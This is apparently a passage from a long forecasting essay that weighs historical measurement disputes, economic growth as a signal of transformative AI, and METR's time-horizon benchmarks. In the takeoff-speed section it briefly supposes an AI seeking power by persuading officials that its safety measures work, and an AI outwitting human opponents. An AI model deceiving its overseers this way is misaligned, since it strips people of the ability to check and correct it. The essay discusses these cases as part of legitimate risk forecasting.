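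McPeters's team noticed a sudden jump in suspect readings in the summer of 1984, when it processed the data for October 1983. It first considered a fault in the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life. It then checked a ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units where the satellite gave less than 180. The station was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, the station's readings for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague. Farman's paper came out five months later, before the conference took place.

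This account comes from NASA staff with a reputation to defend, though the submitted summary supports its main claim. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt posted a copy in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Farman gave a less favorable account in an interview that a reader quotes under Schmidt's article, saying that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data "but no-one was looking at it".

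The popular version is also partly true. The instrument's software worked out each ozone total from 21 standard profiles, which reflected its designers' idea of a normal atmosphere. The profiles ran from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process anything far below 200.

Poor communication caused some of the delay. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to ask NASA whether satellites could confirm the low values, but his letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. At a conference in 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented very low readings from another station. Another reader of Schmidt's article recalls that people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration.

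By August 1985, about a year after the team first saw the suspect readings, NASA's maps showed that the ozone hole covered Antarctica. Scientists did not establish the cause until 1987, when aircraft measurements supported the explanation that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, rather than changes in air movement or the solar cycle.

### Neutrinos from the sun

The chemist Raymond Davis filled a tank in a South Dakota gold mine with 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid to count neutrinos from the sun. A few of the neutrinos would turn chlorine atoms in the fluid into argon, which he could extract and count. He published his first results in 1968. The rate he measured eventually settled at about a third of what the astrophysicist John Bahcall had calculated.

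McDonald's Nobel lecture (2018) lists three possible explanations for the shortage of solar neutrinos: the experiment was wrong, the theory of the sun was wrong, or something happened to the neutrinos on the way. *Solar neutrinos* (2025) reports that most people blamed the solar model for a decade or more. This was reasonable, because most of the neutrinos Davis counted come from a rare reaction whose rate depends on roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the sun's centre. A core only about 4% cooler would have cut them to a third, since 0.957^25 is about 0.33. Bahcall's review *Solar Neutrinos: Where We Are, Where We Are Going* recalls that a number of authors invented unusual solar models to remove the conflict.

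Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo proposed the third explanation as early as 1969. Neutrinos come in three types, and Davis's tank could detect only the electron type, the type the sun makes. Gribov and Pontecorvo suggested that some of these change into a harder-to-detect type before reaching the earth, a process called oscillation. Bahcall and Davis recall in *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy* that nearly all the particle physicists they talked to disbelieved it. The proposal required the types to mix much more strongly than quarks do, which most theorists thought unlikely.

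Researchers tested the three explanations separately. Davis's team made radioactive argon inside the tank and checked that they could recover it. Other scientists checked the solar model by using vibrations on the sun's surface to work out the speed of sound inside. According to *Global Seismology of the Sun* (2016), a solar model altered to match Davis's count would have gotten the speed of sound in the core wrong by about 10%, a much larger error than the standard model's. Detectors that used water and gallium also found too few neutrinos, and no solar model could fit the results from all three kinds of detector. By 1997 Bahcall had concluded, in *An Introduction To Solar Neutrino Research*, that either at least three of the four experiments were misleading or the physics of neutrinos needed revision.

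The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada settled the matter in 2002. It used heavy water, in which one reaction responds only to electron-type neutrinos and another responds equally to all three types. *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions* reports 1.76 million electron-type neutrinos per square centimetre per second, out of a total of 5.09 million. The total matched the solar models. Davis's count and Bahcall's model had both been about right for 34 years. The mistake was the assumption used to compare them, that neutrinos arrive as the same type that left the sun.

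The dispute could have ended sooner. Davis's experiment was the only one to produce solar neutrino data between 1968 and 1988. Bahcall and Davis write that the United States never funded a gallium detector, partly because physicists thought astronomers should pay for it and astronomers thought physicists should.

### Uranus and Mercury

Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to explain an anomaly in another planet's orbit. He was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan, so the form of such an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is correct. He calculated where Neptune would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found it within one degree of that position on the first night he looked.

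In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds, or about 0.012 degrees, a century. An amateur astronomer reported seeing Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain the excess, cross the sun, but observers looked for it during eclipses for decades and never confirmed it. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity gave 43 arcseconds without any adjustment.

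People who backed Vulcan in 1860 had the discovery of Neptune as a precedent. Both planets were reasonable proposals because astronomers could look for them. Imre Lakatos later judged repairs to a theory by whether they predicted something new.

### Lessons the cases support

In both disputes where the reading was wrong, the stated margin of error was far too small because the researchers had estimated only the errors they knew about. Christy put the margin on the satellite trend at 0.05 °C a decade, but the falling orbits alone had shifted the trend by 0.12. OPERA allowed 7.4 nanoseconds for equipment errors, but the cable added 73. A survey of AI use with thousands of respondents can likewise have a tiny sampling error and still be wrong because a question was misleading.

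Repeating a measurement helps only if the repeat could avoid the original fault. OPERA's 20 extra neutrinos passed through the same faulty timing system, while ICARUS needed only seven because it had its own clock. Rerunning an AI benchmark with the same questions and marking scheme has the same limitation. An independent check can also be wrong, as the South Pole station and the balloons were, so one disagreement should not be enough to dismiss a reading.

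The doubts that proved right became specific enough to test. Wentz and Schabel showed how large the satellite error was and in which years it grew fastest, and physicists used cosmic rays to date the OPERA fault to within months. The Vulcan hypothesis was wrong, but it was also specific enough for astronomers to test and reject.

Trusting theory over the instrument gave physicists the right answer for OPERA and the wrong one for solar neutrinos. They had searched for violations of relativity many times and found none, but their case against neutrino oscillation was an analogy with quarks that few people had tested. A forecaster who keeps a belief despite a contrary indicator should therefore ask how many attempts to refute the belief have failed, which may have little to do with how many experts hold it.

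The history doesn't show that the wrong sign in the UAH record lasted because the team liked the result. But people do tend to look less hard for errors in a result they expected, which may be why published values of some physical constants have moved slowly toward the right figure instead of jumping to it.

None of these cases shows how often instruments or theories are at fault. Writers retell them because the answer was surprising and was eventually found, while most minor instrument faults never become famous and unsolved disputes make poor stories. Bahcall came closer to a general rate in *Solar Neutrino Experiments*, where he wrote that astronomical puzzles almost never lead to new physics. That was one expert's impression, and he still bet, correctly, that the solar neutrino problem would be an exception. A forecaster who cites Neptune to protect a theory, or the ozone hole to defend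 a startling reading, could as easily cite Vulcan or OPERA for the opposite conclusion. Famous cases also change in the retelling, as the story of NASA's deleted data did.

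## Does economic growth show how close transformative AI is?

Ordinary economic growth is strong evidence against the belief that AI will soon cause explosive growth after a visible build-up. It is weak evidence against explosive growth that comes with little warning, and almost no evidence about how capable AI systems are.

### Why Christiano watches output

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, he argues that incredibly powerful AI would make output grow much faster, but that people will first have AI that is merely very powerful, which might produce growth of 50% a year instead of 100%. He thinks years, rather than months, will probably separate the two kinds of AI. He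 also considers output a good indicator of other effects, including large military advantages.

History gives him some support. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found no such jump during the industrial revolution. The only cases were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and output figures for those periods are partly guesswork.

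Even a slow takeoff might give only a few years' notice. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which AI can replace people in any job, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the model, AI output triples every year. If human output grows 3% a year, total growth looks like this.

| Years before the first one-year doubling | Growth in that year |
|---|---|
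| 6 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 1 | 53% |

If AI output triples every year, the economy grows 2.2-fold in the four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But until about four years before that doubling, a forecaster could easily mistake the growth for a good year. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would grow by only about a quarter in the four years before the doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. If it triples, growth of 3% means the doubling is probably at least five years away, but it could be fifty.

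### Kokotajlo's case against

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but the two may depend on different AI abilities and come after different delays. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to arrive together. He compares using growth trends to predict AI to using global temperature trends to predict fossil fuel use.

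He gives several ways the point of no return could come before growth speeds up. The most advanced AI systems may be too expensive to speed up the whole economy, which requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might still pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Faster growth also requires new products, factories and robots, which take years to build, whereas power can shift quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. An AI system that wanted power might only need to persuade officials that its safety measures worked and that the critics were paranoid.

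Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by five conditions in the period before the point of no return: there are smaller AI failures that people can learn from, the important systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects are near the front, and the world is already changing in strange ways. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if economic output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Kokotajlo imagines a case that this test would misclassify. A government pools its computers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon outwits its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so the four-year doubling still comes first. The takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, although people had little warning before the AI outwitted its opponents.

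These arguments show that growth is a noisy signal, but Kokotajlo acknowledged that they don't show the point of no return will come first. His five conditions are also hard to score, which he accepted in order to describe what forecasters care about.

The dispute depends largely on how long firms need to deploy a system widely enough to double the economy and how long researchers need to build a much stronger one. If firms need five years and researchers need one, growth will give little warning of the stronger system, but if researchers need ten, Christiano will probably be right.

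### Europe before 1700

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* raised a good objection to Kokotajlo's historical example, that Europeans dominated much of the world before world growth visibly accelerated. The commenter argued that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700 and cited population figures from the Maddison Project, a database of historical economic estimates. Population figures are relevant because in a poor farming economy, more output mostly meant more people. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew from about 2 million in 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500, 8.6 million in 1700 and 21.2 million in 1820, which is about 0.14% a year, then 0.4%, then 0.75%.

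Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, but the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. The critic was less sure of the world figures than of those for single countries, and thought the country figures were the better guide.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world output, but replied that an observer would have recognised a new pattern only around 1700, when the outcome was already settled. The critic gave a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and observers accept that something fundamental has changed only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo conceded that the history was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return,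 though he still found such a gap plausible.

The corrected analogy gives less support for ignoring growth in 2026. Doubling in 15 years means growth of about 4.7% a year, and doubling in 7 means about 10%. A careful observer would notice either rate, even if colleagues attributed it to recovery from a recession, and the United States has had neither. But conquest and growth were not closely linked even among the conquerors. Spain conquered much of the Americas, yet its growth sped up less than Britain's between 1500 and 1700. The analogy also rests on one episode, and Kokotajlo warned against relying on it heavily.

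### How falling prices hide abundance

GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. If AI makes something nearly free, people usually spend less on it, so its continued growth soon adds almost nothing to GDP growth.

Suppose people spend $4 of every $100 on paperwork, such as contracts and translations, and $96 on care from other people. AI doubles the amount of paperwork every year. People don't need that much more, so its price falls by three-quarters each year and spending on it halves. The amount and price of care stay the same.

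| Year | Growth in paperwork | Spending on paperwork at the start of the year | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $4.00 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 100% | $2.00 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 100% | $1.00 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 100% | $0.50 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 100% | less than $0.01 | less than 0.01% |

After ten years people have 1,024 times as much paperwork, and GDP is about 8% larger. (American statisticians average the prices at the beginning and end of each period, which would give about 5%.) At the first year's prices, the economy would be 42 times as large. That figure is no better a measure, because people don't value the thousandth contract as much as the first.

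GDP can also rise by a similar amount after a large advance in AI and after a far larger one. Suppose people always buy the same mixture of goods, and AI makes half of it by value ten times cheaper. A mixture that cost $100 now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the same income buys only about twice as much.

The economist Philip Trammell, who also worked on the survey and the tracker described below, thinks better price data would not fix the problem. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, but as they spend more of their money on music, GDP growth falls towards 1%. This happens because GDP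 averages goods whose share of spending changes as people get richer.

Trammell accepts that GDP is useful for many comparisons. People in a country with a higher GDP are usually better off, and so are people in a later decade of the same country's history. But of two possible futures, the one with faster growth isn't necessarily better or more technologically advanced. Trammell thinks that full automation will probably happen, and that it could make growth millions of times faster. Yet he thinks there is roughly a one-half chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires a tenfold acceleration, so AI could do nearly everything people do and still not meet it.

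This is a reason to expect less from GDP in the long run, but it is a poor explanation of ordinary growth in 2026, because in the example the first years of abundance still raise growth. Believers who use this argument now should be able to name the goods that AI has made abundant and show how much people used to spend on them. If people spent very little, AI has not yet transformed much of what they pay for.

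### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus considered the hypothesis that improvements in computing will eventually make growth accelerate without limit. He looked for signs of this in the economy besides growth itself. For practical purposes, he took growth of 20% a year as the threshold.

He argued that the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if a 10% fall in the relative price of capital leads firms to use more than 10% more capital per worker. In that case, capital takes a growing share of income, computers help produce more computers, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, people become the bottleneck, and cheaper computing eventually stops mattering.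 In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improved 10% a year, growth took off after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research group led by Erik Brynjolfsson, has since included three of them in its Takeoff Tracker, which it describes in *Tracking the economic singularity*.

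| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth accelerating | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive | One strong and two mild |
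| Productivity gains missing from the statistics | Negative | Dropped for now, hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He projected that capital's share of income would not reach 80%, the level at which growth took off in his simulation, until around 2100, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Both projections assume that the trends continue at their existing pace, so they would be too late if AI made labour easier to replace.

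The same change in the capital–output ratio can count for or against an approaching takeoff, depending on the assumption that links the two. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approached, so the ratio would rise. The Stanford researchers think each machine would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio would fall. Until economists settle which is right, neither a rise nor a fall is evidence of takeoff.

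In June 2026 the tracker rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of takeoff, three as mild evidence, seven as neutral and none as contrary evidence. The neutral ones included output growth, productivity and real interest rates. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they would then see less reason to save. The researchers found no decisive evidence of takeoff.

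The tracker's two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. Each indicator is compared with simulations in which it stayed around its 2010 level. A reading in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. An indicator that was already rising before 2019 can therefore earn a strong rating by continuing to rise, without accelerating. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends. Chance alone would put about 2.4 of the twelve indicators in the top fifth. The tracker found five, but several of them overlap. The tracker is better evidence that the economy is becoming more capital-intensive than that AI is the cause.

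### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how much economic growth they expect from AI. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, and the Chicago Fed published it. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

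Respondents forecast American growth under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. These are the median forecasts of annual growth, with the AI industry and policy groups combined.

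| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects it to add only about one percentage point to growth. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, regulation, infrastructure shortages and the record of earlier technologies. Christiano's reasoning would suggest far faster growth from such systems.

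Median forecasts hide some of the disagreement among experts. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10% a year in the rapid scenario, but Karger and colleagues capped the figures at 10% when they combined forecasts. They also found that experts disagreed about the economy of the 2040s mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Further progress in AI may therefore do little to reduce their disagreement.

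Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who finished were younger and less often cited than those invited, though reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference. The survey also ended before the most striking AI results in mathematics of 2026.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and institutions can change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it does very well, and on open-ended tasks. Their view predicts ordinary growth alongside famous proofs, but so does the view that AI has little use outside mathematics and programming, so growth alone can't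 show which is right. A sudden jump in output soon after the release of a new model, before firms had reorganised, would count against Kapoor and his co-authors.

### American productivity in 2026

The latest productivity figures look better than the growth forecasts, but they are hard to interpret. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported the first official estimate for the third quarter, which BLS raised to 4.9% a month later. Both are annualized rates, equivalent to rises of about 0.9% and 1.2% within the quarter, but manufacturing productivity fell.

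The longer averages are steadier. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019. The share of output that goes to workers was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) described the same gap between output and pay. Nordhaus's model predicts a falling labour share, but the share had been declining since well before generative AI.

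Economists disagree about how much AI will add to productivity growth. In the studies that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu estimates 0.07 percentage points a year for total factor productivity, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate between 0.5 and 1.3. The data can't yet settle this disagreement. Assume that productivity growth varies by about one point from year to year for unrelated reasons. Even if economists knew what growth would have been without AI, they would need two or three years of data to detect an effect of 1.3 points with reasonable confidence, 16 years for 0.5 points, and about 800 years for 0.07.

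Large effects are easier to exclude. If AI were adding three points a year to American productivity growth, productivity would otherwise be falling, which is hard to believe. If it were adding one point, growth without it would be about 1.4%, close to the rate before 2019. The averages alone allow for that, but it is hard to reconcile with the timing, because Carollo and colleagues found that most of the improvement came before generative AI spread.

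### Which beliefs ordinary growth counts against

Bayes's theorem gives a rough estimate of how much confidence each belief should lose. Suppose that, before looking at growth, a forecaster gave a 30% chance that world output will double in a single year within the next three years. The linking assumption is that takeoff will be slow. Christiano has put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%, and Kokotajlo, using the same definition, at about 15%.

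If the doubling is close and takeoff is slow, growth should already be well above normal, so I assign ordinary growth a probability of 0.05. I assign it 0.9 if the doubling is close and takeoff is fast, and 0.95 if no doubling is coming. For a doubling within ten years, ordinary growth is more likely even under a slow takeoff, because growth in the tripling model looks normal until about four years before the doubling. I then assign it 0.6 under a slow takeoff and 0.95 otherwise.

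| Belief, with a 30% chance at the start | After ordinary growth, if slow takeoff had a 70% chance | After ordinary growth, if slow takeoff had a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles in one year within three years | 12% | 26% |
| Output doubles in one year within ten years | 24% | 29% |

A forecaster who shares Christiano's view of takeoff should therefore become much more doubtful about an imminent explosion, and somewhat more doubtful about one in the next decade. They should also expect less warning. If the doubling does come within three years, the chance that takeoff is slow falls from 70% to about 11%. The contributor who quoted Christiano instead recommended moving from "slow takeoff with economic consequences" to a slow takeoff without them. That keeps the idea of gradual progress but removes the part that growth statistics can test.

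Beliefs about what AI systems can do should change much less. One way to estimate the effect is to fit bell curves to the surveyed economists' combined growth forecasts for 2025–29, one for all scenarios together and one for rapid progress alone. If growth then averaged 2.3% over those years, the 14% chance they gave to rapid progress would fall to about 8%. Five years of ordinary growth would not rule out rapid progress, because the economists didn't expect it to raise growth much by 2030.

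The same figures determine how forecasters should respond if the world economy has a year of growth clearly outside its normal range. A forecaster who gave slow takeoff a 70% chance should raise the probability of a doubling within three years from 30% to about 86%. One who gave it 15% should raise the probability only to about 66%, because on that view a doubling would probably come without such a year, and so the growth is more likely to have some other cause.

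## Do benchmarks and time horizons show how fast AI is improving?

Tests of AI systems give strong evidence that AI has improved quickly. They can also be used to estimate how quickly it has improved on a particular set of tasks. But they are a poor guide to how much more capable AI has become in general, and a forecaster who uses them to predict when transformative AI will arrive has to rely mostly on other assumptions.

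### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A benchmark score such as 70% has no obvious meaning outside the benchmark, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes using a system's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

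METR times software engineers on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), and a scoring program checks their results. Each task usually gets about four attempts. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours would give a length of 2 hours. It then gives AI systems the same instructions, runs each system on each task several times without help, and checks the results with the same scoring program.

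Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes, and the left-hand side is the natural logarithm of its odds of success. The number α reflects the system's ability, and β how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the time horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the odds are 1, their logarithm is 0, and log₂(t) = α ÷ β. The time horizon is therefore 2^(α ÷ β) minutes.

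An invented system with α at 3.6 and β at 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Its curve looks like this.

| Time a person needs | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 23% |
| 17 hours | 8% |

The 64 minutes are a person's working time. The system might need three minutes or all night, and the horizon would be the same.

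A system with a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes is closer to reliably completing about half of hour-long tasks and reliably failing the rest than to having an even chance on each one. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a system tried the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If each attempt had succeeded or failed independently, with the probability on the curve, the figure would have been about 60%.

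People who need dependable work often look at the 80% horizon, which is 13 minutes for the invented system. But METR (2026) warned in a note on the limits of its method that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because one curve with two parameters has to fit short and long tasks together. Suppose the invented system improves only at very long tasks. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, perhaps with β at 0.4 and a 50% horizon of 80 minutes. The system's 80% horizon drops from 13 minutes to 7, although it is no worse at any task.

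### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's first plot, in March 2025, showed the time horizon of the leading systems doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. These are the doubling times in days.

| Period | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
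| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figure for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old estimates for systems from before 2023. From 2023 onward, the new tasks show noticeably faster progress. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and considers them better overall, but the change shows that the measured trend depends on the tasks as well as the systems. A forecaster who compared an old estimate for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5 would find that the horizon grew about 25-fold, whereas using the new tasks for both gives about 59-fold.

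METR published its next update in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some AI abilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, which matches the 131-day doubling time since 2023 but not the seven months METR first announced.

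The update also included tasks that need judgement, and AI systems did worse on these. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives a plausible reason. Developers improve AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and success is easiest to reward where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

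METR scored all its earlier tasks automatically. Developers can train models for this kind of task, so the time horizon on such tasks may grow much faster than the horizon on work in general.

### Five questions about a borrowed unit

Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as an example of a broader method of expressing ability in a familiar external unit. The time horizon uses human time, but a robotics benchmark might use another unit. They list five questions for judging whether such a measure is valid.

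- Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that solving them shows the kind of ability people have in mind?
- Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability enough to predict who will succeed at what?
- Does the unit mean the same thing for every task, does it reflect something people care about, and have researchers measured it well?
- Does the unit predict which tasks AI systems find difficult?
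- Does an equal step in the unit mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They assume that the answers to the first three are yes and test the other two with METR's data. Human time predicts difficulty well overall for software tasks, but much less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite an attempt by METR to build horizons from questions about videos, where the time people took had little to do with whether AI systems succeeded. They also cite a 2026 study that found a weak relationship across a wide range of paid work. A forecaster who hears that "AI can now do twelve-hour tasks" should therefore assume that the claim covers little beyond software.

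### Uncertain human times

METR could not get usable timings from people for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on experts' estimates. Timings are scarcest for long tasks, which determine the horizons of the strongest systems. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November 2026, tested how much uncertainty about the time people take to complete tasks affects the results. Including that uncertainty widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in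 every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is steadier than the horizons themselves because a constant error doesn't change it, just as a constant error in inflation cannot explain a slowdown in productivity. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the trend line on a log scale is too high but has the same slope. With a doubling time of 131 days, AI would reach any given horizon about five months later than the line shows.

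An error that grows with task length is more serious because it distorts the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the public data cannot test. If so, a task recorded as eight hours might take an ordinary engineer sixteen, while a four-minute task would still take about four minutes. The plot would then understate the horizons of recent systems relative to older ones, and true growth would be faster than it shows.

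METR (2026) reported another error in March. It had made a mistake in regularisation, a technique that pulls a fitted curve away from extreme values. Fixing it cut the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less. METR added that its results were becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices because the strongest systems were failing fewer and fewer of its tasks.

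### A fifteenfold jump that may be small

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and estimated its shape from the data. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but barely at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

Suppose a system succeeds at 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes. If its success rate were two percentage points higher at every task length, its horizon would be 30 minutes, and if it were two points lower, 2 minutes. A four-point difference in success rate therefore changes the horizon fifteenfold. For the earlier invented system, whose success falls more steeply with task length, the same difference would change the horizon by only about 20%.

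Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was in the easier range, and so were the systems that followed it. Some of the progress in those years was therefore less impressive than it looked, and later progress was more impressive by comparison.

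The new curves were better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so we can learn little about 2026 from the correction. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

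One of their models also gives each system an ability score. Human times help to fit the model, but the score is not converted into hours. After rescaling, the scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. METR's plot may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its estimates in hours are poor.

Nguyen and Fithian worry most about what happens beyond METR's longest tasks, which are about 30 hours long. Nobody knows whether a two-week task is much harder for an AI system than a two-day one, or only longer. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond a day, a modest improvement in AI systems could cause time horizons to rise from days to weeks. If difficulty instead rises more steeply with task length, horizons could stall even as the systems keep improving.

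### Why no scale has equal steps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the complaint to every measure of AI capability, arguing that none has an interval scale or a true zero. Claims that progress is "accelerating" or "a bigger leap than last time" require an interval scale, on which each step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Claims such as "twice as capable" also require a true zero.

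A test score differs from the ability the test measures, and that ability differs from what people care about. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first has 1.5 times the marks and 2.25 times the odds of answering a question correctly. Both ratios are correct, but neither measures how much better the first pupil is at maths.

METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one release would have added more capability than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Most people use the logarithm of the horizon instead, which turns the steeply rising curve into a straight line, but the data don't require that choice.

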